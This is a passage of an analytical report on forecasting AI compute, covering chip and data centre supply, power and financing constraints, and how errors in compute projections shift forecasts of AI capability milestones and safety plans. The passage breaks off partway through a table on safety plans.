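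The leading developers have kept expanding faster than the industry as a whole. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Dean had projected that the leading company's costs would grow about 3x a year, which matches the estimate for OpenAI. But if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, 3x the spending buys 3.9x the compute, somewhat more than the 3.4x he projected.

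### Suppliers and buyers guided too low

Dean started from TSMC's plan to expand packaging 1.6x a year and SK Hynix's matching projection for memory demand. Both appear to have been too cautious, judging indirectly from chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times that added in 2024. If chip efficiency rose at its usual 1.35x, the total area of AI chips doubled, and packaging had to grow about as much. Dean's first guess of 2x was therefore probably closer than his final 1.65x.

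The buyers also underestimated their own spending. By Dean's figures, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spent $226 billion in 2024 and announced $320 billion for 2025, 42% more. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies actually grew about 70%, which would bring the total to roughly $385 billion. Outside forecasters underestimated demand too. AI Futures Project reports that participants in a survey about 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about a factor of two.

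Companies have some reason to project low, because a supplier with too much packaging capacity has to pay for idle machines, while one with too little can still sell everything it makes. That incentive may persist, but how far off the projections are probably depends on how fast demand is growing. TSMC's 1.6x projection would have been too high if AI companies had cut their orders in 2025.

### What such a short record can prove

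Most of these forecasts were too low, but they are not independent tests. Cotra and Davidson assumed the same rate of algorithmic progress, and strong demand for AI pushed up the chip sales, capital spending and revenue that the 2025 forecasts covered. Epoch AI says that Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, a surge that a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have missed. The record therefore contains perhaps two separate surprises, the stall after 2017 and the boom after ChatGPT, and they went in opposite directions. Nobody has yet tested a projection of the world's AI chips against a fall in investment, so the recent run of low forecasts is a poor reason to raise the next one.

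Dean's accuracy is also weak evidence of skill. He published in April 2025, less than nine months before the date he was forecasting, and customers had already ordered many of that year's chips by then. Under the random-walk formula, the typical one-year error is a factor of 1.2. Dean was off by a factor of 1.1 for chips sold and up to 1.5 for chips running. His projection of 100 million H100e for the end of 2027 will be a better test because orders placed by early 2025 determined much less of that total.

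The outcomes used to judge past projections are also estimates. To count Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among its chip models, mostly using comments from its earnings reports, then uses estimated prices to work out how many of each Nvidia shipped. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. The typical margin of error is 1.5x either way, so a 10% difference between forecast and outcome means little. Growth rates are more reliable than levels if the same bias affects every year's estimate, because the bias cancels out. The unit also matters, since a forecast that is right in H100e can still be too low by Li's measure of the capacity to run AI agents.

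Epoch AI also supplied data for some of the forecasts that are now checked against its estimates. Dean took his trend in chip efficiency from its data and checked his estimates of company holdings against its earlier work. He later gave feedback on its May 2026 analysis. Crox and Alexander both rely on its growth rates. If Epoch AI has made an error, for example in estimating how many chips Google receives, that error could affect both a forecast and the figure used to check it. Electricity use and satellite images of data centres could provide a more independent check, as long as analysts don't use the same assumptions to estimate chip numbers from them.

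## How much announced capacity gets built?

Compute projections for 2030 depend on data centres that companies have announced but not yet built. Developers in the United States have announced far more than they will build, and many ask several utilities to connect the same project. Forecasters who allowed for this have still underestimated capacity. BloombergNEF expected about 41 GW of US data centres at the end of 2025, but Utility Dive reports there were more than 47 GW.

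### What each kind of evidence is worth

Evidence that a project will be built gets stronger as its builder spends more money on it, so a press statement, which costs almost nothing, is weak evidence. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), the US pipeline of announced projects grew by 101 GW between December 2025 and July 2026, more than twice the capacity that existed at the end of 2025. Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest projects, which add up to 87 GW. Experienced developers are also planning much larger projects than they have built before. At the end of 2025, the median project among the 100 was 8.7 times as large as anything its developer had finished.

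Developers who request a grid connection specify a location and a size, but they usually commit to little. Astrid Atkinson, who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that utilities receive five to ten times as many requests as there are data centres being built. Permits take more work to obtain and often list equipment from which analysts can estimate a site's power, but they don't require the developer to build.

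Buyers commit money when they order chips, but the orders don't settle where or when the chips will run. BloombergNEF's second scenario, based on expected chip sales, has 63 GW more capacity in the United States by 2033 than its main forecast, which accounts for limits on energy. If the main forecast is right, buyers will install some of those chips abroad, scrap old ones sooner or order fewer.

Construction visible in satellite images is much harder to fake or duplicate. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that only about a fifth of the American projects to power data centres with their own gas plants have started clearing land or building. Epoch AI's database combines satellite images with permits and company statements. For the largest sites, Epoch expects its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3, and its opening dates to be within three months,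 about 80% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covers 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute.

Even an operating site can draw much less power than its stated capacity. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the Californian utility PG&E, whose data centre customers peak at 67% of their nameplate load on average.

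### One data centre, five requests

Koomey told St. John in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That’s a big problem* that a developer may approach five or more utilities about a single data centre. If five of them plan for it, they prepare for five times the load. Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026) reports that Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at Berkeley, raised the same problem and said developers want a place in line wherever power becomes available first. Utilities don't share their lists of requests, and there is no public register they could use to spot a project that appears on several.

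Other requests are speculative. They come from developers who have land and a possible grid connection but no customer for the finished building. Comparing lists across utilities would remove duplicate requests but not speculative ones.

Nobody knows how much of the national total is duplicated. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey 2026), a guide for regulators written with the organisation GridLab, calls inflated requests an open question. It advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth, and warns of a long history of overestimating the electricity that computers use. That history is real, but Koomey also worked on the 2016 projection that missed the growth from AI.

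Bessasparis and colleagues describe several ways utilities discount their lists. Georgia Power gives each project probabilities for whether the developer will choose that location and that utility, when the project will start, and how much power it will use. It then runs thousands of simulations and plans for the median. Suppose a developer requests 1,000 MW, has a 40% chance of choosing the site, and would use 70% of what it requested. The request adds 280 MW to expected demand, but the actual result will be either 700 MW or nothing. If a utility has only a few customers of that size, its forecast can be far from actual demand even if its probabilities are right. Georgia Power's list shrank by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025.

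AEP Ohio counts only customers that have signed agreements. Under its tariff, which Ohio's regulators approved in 2025, a data centre must pay, over 12 years, for at least 85% of the power it requested, even if it uses less. Requests then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the missing 17 GW was probably never going to be built, but the tariff may also have sent serious developers to other states, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the demand was speculative.

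Utilities also have a reason to accept high forecasts, because in most of the country they earn a guaranteed return on the plants they build. London Economics International (2025) found that outlooks for data centre demand tend to be too high. Georgia Power's record partly supports this. *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* (Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues) compared the utility's past forecasts with actual peak demand and found that those from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high. Forecasts from 2017 were much closer, until the 2023 forecast projected steep growth again.

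Manickaraj and colleagues then tested the current forecasts. By their estimate, utilities in four southeastern states expect data centre capacity to grow from 4.3 GW in 2025 to 14.3 GW in 2031. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations with growth rates drawn from 15 published forecasts. Only 218 exceeded the utilities' figure, so they conclude that the forecast has less than a 0.22% chance of coming true.

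That probability is far too low. The simulations compare the utilities with other forecasters, who have since raised their numbers. If the Southeast grew at the national rates in BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast, it would have about 12 GW in 2031. The result also depends on the starting level in 2025. Manickaraj and colleagues note that utility filings might imply 5.1 to 6.7 GW for that year, and from 5.1 GW the same growth gives 14.1 GW in 2031, almost exactly what the utilities expect.

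### Why current forecasts disagree

| Forecast | What it covers | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Electricity use, world | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |
| BloombergNEF | Capacity, United States | 47 GW | 118 GW | 20% |
| Manickaraj and colleagues, middle half of simulations | Capacity, Southeast | 4.3 GW | 7.1 to 8.9 GW | 11 to 16% |
| Southeastern utilities | Capacity, Southeast | 4.3 GW | 13 GW | 25% |

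Part of the disagreement arises because BloombergNEF counts installed capacity and the IEA counts electricity consumed. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh for 2030 is an average of 108 GW for the whole world, less than the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects to be installed in the United States alone. On the IEA's figures, the United States has about 43 to 44% of the world market, so its data centres used roughly 210 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 24 GW, about half of the 47 GW installed. If that ratio holds, BloombergNEF's 2030 forecast for the United States amounts to about 530 TWh, around 30% more than the IEA's 410 TWh or so.

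The rest comes mainly from how forecasters treat announcements. The IEA has kept its projection close to its 2025 one because it thinks bottlenecks make faster growth before 2030 less likely, however many projects companies announce. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52% in seven months, which it attributes mainly to growth in the announced pipeline. Its 2035 figure rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. The latest increase, 88 GW, equals nearly nine-tenths of the 101 GW of new announcements. If the announcements were the only cause, BloombergNEF would be expecting that share of them to be built, which seems high when many of the developers are first-time builders.

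Other forecasts differ more widely. BloombergNEF found a spread of about 100 GW among published estimates for 2030, with S&P's above 180 GW. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centres will need the equivalent of 12% of US power generation in 2035, or 18% in its high case, while BloombergNEF's main forecast implies about 20%. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* gives three reasons to doubt that growth on this scale is possible: AI companies have not shown that they can earn enough to pay for it, voters dislike data centres, and new power plants wait years for grid connections.

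An electricity forecast can also imply much slower growth in compute than a chip forecast. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. With Dean's 1.26x yearly gain in energy efficiency, they would do about 9.5 times as much computing, compared with 58 times at his compute growth rate of 2.25x a year. This conversion is unreliable, however, because the IEA puts the 2025 rise in this electricity use at 50%, while the stock of AI chips sold tripled that year. Either compute per unit of electricity improved much faster than Dean assumes, or the two sources are counting different things.

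### Planned and actual opening dates

The compute in the world's largest AI data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, from 80,000 H100 equivalents at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Epoch AI estimated this rate from only ten record-setting data centres, and when it varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. The record for power has doubled every ten months, compared with every seven for compute, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

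Several of these sites opened close to the dates their builders gave in 2025. In the table, the announced dates come from Crusoe (which is building the Abilene campus for OpenAI), Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk, and the outcomes come from Epoch AI's database.

| Site | Announced | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas, first two buildings | First half of 2025 | One by September 2025, both by December | 3 to 6 months |
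| Stargate Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | November 2026 (projected) | About 4 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | Early 2026 | Between late January and mid-April 2026 | Little or none |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 2026 | First chips by October 2025, 1 million H100e by October 2026 (projected) | None |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Within weeks of July 2025 | Between early September and mid-October 2025 | 1 to 2 months |

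Crusoe's dates were for switching on the power, which happens before the chips are running, so part of the Abilene delay comes from comparing different milestones. A delay of a few months matters little to a projection for 2030. But these sites are among the largest that exist, so the list excludes any project that stalled for years. Epoch AI thinks future sites are more likely to open late than early. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be delayed.

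The size of the largest AI data center over the next few years depends on very few projects. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100e) until the second half of 2027. The largest site's capacity would then return to its trend with a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa (3.5 million H100e in November 2027) and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (3.7 million at the start of 2028). Neither had a working AI chip in spring 2026. If both open a year late, Google's Goodnight site (2 million H100e) could be the largest until late 2028.

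Estimates of build time vary widely depending on the stage they start from. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. BloombergNEF includes the years spent securing land, permits and power, and gets 5.3 years for Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon and 8.4 years for everyone else. On BloombergNEF's figures, a project that began in mid-2026 would open in late 2031 or late 2034. Timelines are getting shorter, and many projects are well advanced before they become public. Still, much of the capacity newcomers are now announcing would not open by 2030, even if they built all of it.

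### Chips, power and permission

High-bandwidth memory is the clearest shortage in the chip supply chain. The IEA reports that the shortage developed over about six months and should last until at least the end of 2027. The previous main bottleneck, packaging, eased within about a year. Memory makers are therefore likely to catch up before 2030, though something else may be scarce by then.

A shortage of the most advanced wafers could limit production. Dean did not expect this until after 2027, but in January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that customers already saw the company's chips as the bottleneck. TSMC planned to raise its capital spending from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. New factories take years to build, so that money will mostly affect supply towards the end of the decade.

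BloombergNEF's power forecast of 118 GW in 2030 requires adding 71 GW in five years. The US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year. If it matches that record every year, it will connect 50 GW, and the other 21 GW must come from power plants at the data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. If the IEA's range refers to generating capacity, it would serve between 9 and 21 GW of demand, so BloombergNEF's forecast needs the top of the range unless the grid connects more than 10 GW a year.

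Gas turbines are the difficulty there. S&P Global reports orders for 51 GW of them in 2025 and 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Orders peaked at 66 GW in 2000 but then collapsed, staying between zero and 11 GW a year through 2023, so manufacturers have good reason to expand slowly.

Local opposition has grown quickly from a low level. BloombergNEF counted 20 data centre cancellations in 2026 by July, and considered opposition a minor factor so far. That month New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium on new data centres. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, that would be 1.6 GW. If the estimate excludes computing equipment, it would be closer to 5 GW. Either figure is small compared with the 101 GW that developers had just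 added to the pipeline, although cancelling a project that was ready to build matters more than adding one that is only planned.

Export controls probably affect who has compute more than how much exists. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it can't sell in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. Trade restrictions on other goods could reduce total compute. The IEA says these restrictions have already affected components for the batteries that smooth a data centre's load and critical minerals for power electronics, and some of these supply chains depend heavily on China.

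### Who pays for it

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). At $41 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 73 GW, roughly what BloombergNEF expects the United States to add by 2030. But the count includes energy contracts, some unrelated items and leases that run for up to 30 years, so only part of the money will buy capacity this decade. These commitments are much firmer than press statements because the companies have signed contracts, though these can be renegotiated.

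The build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in. In June, Epoch AI projected that the same five companies' combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, and an August case study of Anthropic by Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA is more worried about what comes later, because data centre investment has outgrown company balance sheets, which leaves the pace of construction sensitive to what investors expect AI to earn.

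If lenders lose confidence, they can stop funding most of the pipeline in the same quarter. The other constraints, such as a turbine shortage, delay only some projects. A forecaster who treats each project's chances as independent will give a funding halt that broad almost no probability.

### Why the bottlenecks may give way

Buyers are already working around grid constraints. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for US data centres. Only 56% of that capacity has a target date, but BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 needs just 48 GW. Batteries can also help, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. Operators who agree to cut demand at busy times may get a grid connection sooner.

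Suppliers also expand when customers pay. TSMC probably added packaging capacity faster in 2025 than it had planned. Almost every US region ended 2025 with more data centre capacity than BloombergNEF had forecast, and Texas had 8.9 GW instead of 7.4 GW. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that US data centres could feasibly reach 90 GW by 2030, and BloombergNEF's main forecast is now well above that.

This record is a good reason not to treat today's shortage as a limit on capacity in 2030, but all of these responses depend on customers continuing to pay. If they stopped, turbine makers, memory makers and developers would cut back together, as turbine buyers did after 2000.

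## How far does a compute error move an AI timeline?

If customers stopped paying for chips and data centres, AI compute would grow more slowly and AI would reach each level of capability later. A twofold error in the amount of compute typically moves a forecast date by months. A lasting slowdown in compute growth can move it by years, especially if the milestone is far away or algorithmic progress slows too.

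### From growth rates to dates

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Scott Alexander's figures for actual growth were 3.6x a year in physical training compute and 3x a year in algorithms. At those rates, effective compute grows 10.8x a year and developers reach the milestone in 2.9 years.

The table shows what happens if compute grows only 2x a year.

| Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Years to 1,000x | Years to 1,000,000x |
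|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year | 3x a year | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 2x a year | 3x a year | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 2x a year | 1.8x a year | 5.4 | 10.7 |

In the second row, algorithms improve as fast as before. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need chips, so in the third row algorithmic progress slows in proportion. Since ln(2) is 54% of ln(3.6), the logarithm of yearly algorithmic progress also falls to 54% of its old value, reducing that progress from 3x to 1.8x. This lengthens the delay from one year to two and a half.

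An error in the level of compute shifts the timeline much less. Projections of the stock of AI chips five years ahead are typically off by about a factor of two. If developers have half the compute that a forecaster projected, but it keeps growing 3.6x a year, they reach the milestone three and a half months late. If algorithmic progress depends on compute as the third row assumes, the delay is six and a half months, the time compute takes to double. The delay grows to a full year if compute grows only 2x a year and algorithmic progress slows with it.

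Epoch AI models a slowdown by adding a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in a developer's compute. At 3.6x a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years. The extra year makes that 2.8 years, which lowers average growth to about 2.3x a year. Developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, so algorithmic progress might slow before growth in the largest training runs does.

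### A model that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a link between compute and an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

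The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster.

Differentiating the first equation gives the growth rate of the horizon:

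growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress slows. The growth rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

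growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

While compute is growing as fast as it has been, half of this adjustment takes only months. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Both the horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires a constant s. F must then be a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The value of s could change as models get larger, but if it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

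Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth and multiplying the result by projected compute growth, so they don't need separate values for s, λ and β. At OpenAI, horizon and compute had grown at nearly the same rate.

The historical trends alone can't establish cause, because any two exponentially growing quantities have growth rates in a fixed ratio, and OpenAI's staff grew steadily too. The causal claim therefore depends on the two equations.

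### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model implies that if developers train AI systems of several sizes with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the others from benchmark scores.

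They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted one slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The figure would be 100% if each combination's points lay exactly on a line with that slope.

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicts, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss (prediction error) with the best balance of data and model size. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

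The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider them decisive. A curve that flattens as compute rises fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Using that curve lengthens the delay they forecast for one-week tasks from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, a one-week horizon takes more compute to reach, so more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

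### Why distant milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute using OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays AI completing one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

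The opening example shows why the delays differ. Suppose effective compute grows at the fast rate for two years, then at the rate in the third row of the first table.

| Effective compute needed | Without slowdown | With slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | None |
| 1,000x | 2.9 years | 3.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 10,000x | 3.9 years | 5.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000,000x | 5.8 years | 9.0 years | 3.2 years |

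Developers reach the nearest milestone before growth slows. Once growth slows, progress that would have taken a year at the old rate takes ten months longer. An AI can complete longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so it reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability first. More of the progress needed to reach the 80% milestone therefore falls in the slow period.

The longest delays therefore depend on the growth rate after 2030, and the only evidence for that rate is the last year of one company's plan. The delays would also shrink if horizons doubled faster than every seven months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a doubling time of about four months for recent models. At that pace, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028, before most of the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suspects that the recent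 speed-up came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training through trial and error), which they can't keep doing at that rate.

### What OpenAI's plan says now

OpenAI has changed its spending plan several times since the forecast. Whitfill and colleagues took the plan from a September 2025 article in The Information, whose headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later spoke of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. In February 2026 the company lowered its figure to about $600 billion, with a clearer deadline of 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*.

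In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported another increase in the figure. A presentation from the same month puts the cost at $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that this total covers infrastructure as well as compute, so part of the increase may come from a change of definition.

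In the time horizon model, only the yearly growth of spending matters. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 spending. From there, spending would have to grow about 1.45x a year to total $600 billion by 2030, or 1.65x a year to total $856 billion. If each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, compute would grow 1.9x or 2.1x a year. A horizon that grew at the same rate would double every 13 months on the smaller plan and every 11 months on the larger. Both are much longer than the historical seven months, so the larger plan shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

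OpenAI probably plans for its spending to rise quickly at first and level off later. If spending grew at a constant 1.65x a year, it would reach about $366 billion in 2030, more than the $350 billion of revenue the company projects for that year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5x a year, only slightly slower than the 3x of 2023 to 2025.

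Growth in training compute may slow more than growth in total compute, because OpenAI also needs chips to serve its users. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that in early 2026 the company projected training costs of $32 billion for 2026, about $65 billion for 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, training spending doubles in 2027 and then grows only about 1.3x a year. With the same 30% yearly gain in compute per dollar, training compute would grow 1.7x a year from 2028, and the horizon would double about every 16 months.

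OpenAI's disclosed contracts cover less than its July plan. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated in November that they would total $614 billion by 2030 if every project runs on schedule (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). If the two totals cover the same things, OpenAI would need new or undisclosed contracts for the remaining $240 billion or so of the July plan.

### Do chips or researchers limit progress?

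In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make AI systems better at research, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. They say their forecast applies only until such a feedback loop begins.

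They also tried a version in which human researchers matter, using an earlier estimate for OpenAI that gives labour two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and compute one-third. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. In this version, if compute growth fell by half and hiring continued, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

The result hardly changes because compute still acts directly through training, and human staff grows slowly. Automated researchers could multiply much faster. Suppose AI made research labour grow 10x a year instead of 1.6x. With the same weights, effective compute would grow about 10x a year even if physical compute growth fell from 3.6x to 1.9x a year. With human staff alone and no slowdown in physical compute, it would grow about 7x a year. Labour therefore has a small effect only while humans do most of the research.

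That calculation assumes that labour can substitute for experiments however many researchers share each chip. If researchers have to test their ideas in large training runs, a million more of them would mostly wait for results. They could still help by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste and treats it as the main way AI could speed up research once coding is fully automated. With its median settings, improvements in taste alone don't produce an accelerating loop, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

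Time may also limit progress, since some steps can't begin until others finish. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* presents a July 2026 report that found limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research and development. Nobody has observed research done by millions of automated researchers, so the disagreement is mainly about how well substitution works at a scale far beyond existing data. Even if the loop never sustains itself, automation could offset a compute slowdown for a few years.

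### A smaller delay from the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model includes research automation and gives a smaller delay. AI Futures Project applied it after finding that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027, when coding is fully automated, to mid-2029, when superintelligence arrives. The forecasters first set the model to reproduce those dates with no slowdown in the growth of training compute or human staff. When they added the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

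The takeoff therefore starts roughly half a year later and ends about a year later. Compute alone accounts for only part of these delays, because the slowdown also covers staff. The delays are shorter than the four years in Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, partly because the takeoff would begin around the time compute growth slows, and partly because automated research makes up for some of the missing compute. The model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which would shorten the takeoff further.

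The two models also differ on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. With a power law, every doubling takes the same proportional increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Project expects later doublings to take less, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. The flattening curve for Llama and Qwen suggests that later doublings take more, though it comes from models with far shorter horizons. Whitfill and colleagues' delays are upper bounds if the AI Futures Project is right and lower bounds if later doublings take more.

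A delay to one training run has little effect in the AI Futures Model as long as research continues. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. A late data centre could therefore matter little if it postpones one run, but much more if it also leaves researchers short of chips for experiments.

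### Where compute ranks among the uncertainties

Most timelines have a larger source of uncertainty than compute supply. AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty is about how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Kokotajlo, for example, isn't sure whether fully automating coding requires an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years. The second is 1,200 times as long, or about ten more doublings, which would take about six years at seven months each.

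| Uncertainty | Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a milestone needs | Horizon of 100 years instead of one month | 6 years later |
| Compute a milestone needs | Each horizon doubling takes equal effort instead of getting easier | 5 years later |
| Research automation | Weaker speed-up before full automation of coding | 2 years later |
| Compute growth | 2x a year instead of 3.6x | 1 to 2.5 years later |
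| Algorithmic progress | 1.5x a year instead of 3x | 1.2 years later |
| Compute level | Half the projected amount | 3.5 to 6.5 months later |

The second and third rows come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and the last three use the 1,000-fold example. The rows are for different milestones, so their order is only approximate.

The two-year effect of research automation is part of a larger revision. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model, it delayed its date for a superhuman coder, an AI that far outperforms a company's human programmers, from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of the five years, adding experiment compute to the model for another, and changes to other settings for about one more. Lifland then added a year and a half to the new model's median date for full automation of coding,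 mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His final forecast gave a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

Algorithmic progress is hard to separate from the other inputs. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 3.5x a year, but their 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x. If compute and algorithms both continue on trend, a forecaster can extrapolate the time horizon trend without knowing how much each contributed. Their separate contributions matter when compute growth slows, because any algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on chips would continue.

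Evidence about capabilities can also change a forecast faster than evidence about chip supply. In early 2026, AI Futures Project reported that over three months Kokotajlo had moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The compute and staff slowdown moved the start of the takeoff by less than that.

Compute supply matters more for later dates, because existing orders determine less of it. A high compute requirement also causes a longer delay when compute grows slowly. If a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute than a forecaster assumed, it arrives 2.9 years later at the growth rates in the first example, but 5.4 years later if compute grows 2x a year and algorithmic progress slows with it.

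## How should safety plans use compute projections?

Projections of AI compute five years ahead are typically off by about a factor of two, so a safety plan that relies on one should still work if supply is half or double the projected level. The table applies this test to three plans: a legal threshold set in training compute, an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, and a developer's decision to delay its next model.

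| Plan | Measure | Half the compute | As projected | Double the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Notable models above it at the start of 2027 | About 18 | About 30 | About 47 |
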